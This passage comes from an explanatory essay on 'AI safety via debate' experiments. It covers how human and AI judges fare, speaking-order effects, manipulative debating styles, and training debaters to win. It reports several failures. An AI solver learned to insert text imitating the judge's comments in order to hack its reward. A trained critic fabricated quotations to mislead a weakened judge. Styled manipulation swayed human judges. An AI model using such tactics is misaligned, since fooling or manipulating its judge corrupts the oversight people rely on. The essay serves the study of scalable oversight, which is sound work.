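The critic in these experiments may agree with the proposer and isn't trained to win, so it isn't really an advocate. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect adopting a better-informed second opinion. The result shows that a weak judge can make use of a sincere critic, but not how it would respond to one trained to win a particular verdict.

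Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add maths problems and instead describe the condition as a minimum level of ability that the judge must reach.

### Why did people gain more than AI judges?

AI judges also evaluated the debates from the study on supersonic aircraft and other obscure topics. The table shows the results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

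| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 percent | 96.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 percent | 91.3 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 percent | 90.4 percent |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 percent | 84.9 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 percent | 78.9 percent |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 percent | 47.5 percent |

Among the AI judges, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. All the larger models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the study's title gives the impression that people are the better judges. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debaters could add little new information.

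A debate can make a well-informed judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time on her own, and debates point to the right answer 75 percent of the time, independently of what she knows. The odds that she is right are 9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the debate, so she should keep her view whenever the two conflict. If she follows the debate instead, her accuracy drops to 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 may have deferred to debates in this way, to a lesser degree. Gemma's fall to about 50 percent is worse, since it suggests that the debates gave it no useful information and also stopped it from using the information it already had.

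The hidden-story experiments avoided this problem because no judge could know the answer in advance, so every judge started near 50 percent and could only gain. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Debate does well when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less well when it has to change the judge's mind about facts the judge has already seen.

The researchers also tried to give AI judges mistaken beliefs by instructing them to take a certain view of the topic. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. A model that kept its view may simply have been following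 the instructions.

Rahman and colleagues got better results with a similar method. Their AI judges imitated particular kinds of people and were right 78.5 percent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for real people and 69.8 percent for AI judges without a persona. Their results may be better partly because their debaters had reference material to cite, while the Claude debaters argued from what they already knew.

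Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a judge in the majority. Minority judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

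### Does the second speaker have an advantage?

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's theory, when evidence is shared, an advocate may prefer to speak last and never prefers to speak first. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether speaking order affected who won debates between four AI models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair of models debated 145 questions twice. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

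The questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, had no right answers. The experiment can therefore show that order affects who wins, but not whether the judge was making more mistakes. A follower's advantage isn't necessarily a bias, because even a perfectly rational judge can produce one. In the theft case, the prosecution gains from speaking last because it could still play the recording.

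The second speaker may also have succeeded partly because the design often gave it the better side. The first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions clashed with the model's own. Models often switched sides to please this judge, though the description was false and the real judge had instructions to be objective. The second speaker then had to take the other side, which was often the one the models believed. Carro and colleagues find separately that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

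Later experimenters have mostly avoided the issue by having both debaters write at the same time. Elasky and colleagues did this, as did the researchers who studied people and AI judges, who cited the 2025 result as their reason. The researchers in the second study also showed each debate in both orders. Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of hearing the other side first, but they also rule out replies, which reduced the judge's mistakes from five to three in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-city debate.

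### Changing the style but not the facts

In the economic models, if both advocates have the same evidence and show it, the judge reaches the same verdict however they phrase it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use any fact in the story but couldn't add any. The judges were 369 people who hadn't read the story, and each judged one debate.

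In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style. It wrote longer speeches, used technical jargon, committed logical fallacies or relied on *anchoring*, getting people to fix on the first thing they hear. The other side's speeches were the same as in the plain version. The manipulative side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of style from the effect of truth.

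Compared with a neutral baseline, manipulation shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used it, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A debater's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it was the manipulator than when its opponent was. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges per style to show that any one of them works.

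The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average manipulative speech. Liu and colleagues first tried each debate on six AI models and kept it only if the manipulation swayed at least one of them and put none of them off. Otherwise they generated a new version. But training would similarly select for persuasive speeches, with far more attempts, so the estimate may be more accurate for debaters that have trained to win.

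Some of the effect may be rational, because the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, which a sensible judge might give some weight. Only one side manipulated at a time. If both did, the effects might cancel out, as two biased selections of evidence do in Cao and Sun's model, or they might obscure the evidence entirely. The experiment shows that an honest debater can lose votes to a slick one with the same facts. The title's claim that biases compromise debate goes further, because knowing whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to style would require comparing it with other methods of oversight.

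### Training debaters to win

The experiments described so far used models without the debate training that Irving and colleagues proposed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success with this training. Debaters trained on questions about stories the judge could not see raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

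In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as the prover and estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, using questions about long stories. Each debate started from a claim such as "this answer is correct", and a larger AI model checked the last of the smaller claims in place of a person.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the paper's example debate, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 percent even though it could read the story. Its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Its rewards stayed around or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed.

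Guan and Hou attribute this result to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can find, and they say it doesn't refute the protocol. Even that explanation is doubtful, because in the main setup the prover was updated only every fifth round for at most 100 rounds, or at most 20 times. The behavior of a prover that has hardly changed is little evidence of where the incentives lead. The experiment does show that a protocol can be sound in theory but too difficult for a model that can't yet divide a claim into relevant parts.

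Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the most informative training experiment so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

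In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises the solution. One model plays both parts. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go her way, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, so their interests are exactly opposed. The judge stays fixed during training, so, unlike a court, it is committed to how it judges. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure the results.

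Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. She did this rarely at first, but in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse. When Bob was there to object, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

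| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6 percent |
| AI judge, debate | 74.7 percent |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3 percent |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the ordinary AI judge and perfect rewards. The 2-point gain is small and comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. More importantly, accuracy held at its peak. This makes debate more useful than the 2-point gain alone would, because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

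In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favoured, and he soon won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players.

The results also support the economists' bleak view of advocates. Bob's standard instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But rewarding him for one verdict turned him from a neutral critic into an advocate. By the end of training he rarely conceded anything and behaved no differently from a Bob instructed to attack. Some of his objections were good ones about skipped steps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

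Incentives could also push toward correct answers. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual. But they didn't test whether she could learn to give up a goal built in by earlier training, which is much harder than learning to disobey a prompt.

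They also weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed by making up quotations from Alice's solution and accusing her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him even though it had the real text. Certification had made false quotations impossible in the hidden-story experiments, but here the judge had to catch them by checking the text.

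Giving Alice a rebuttal recovered much of the accuracy lost by training with the weak judge, bringing it close to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. Extra turns seem useful mainly when the judge can't or won't check the first objection.

Finally, Kenton and colleagues tested whether Bob could do better if his incentives favored the truth. They trained him on the correct answers, with Alice's solutions held fixed. He learned to say whether a solution was right when they rewarded him for that directly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its first opinion.
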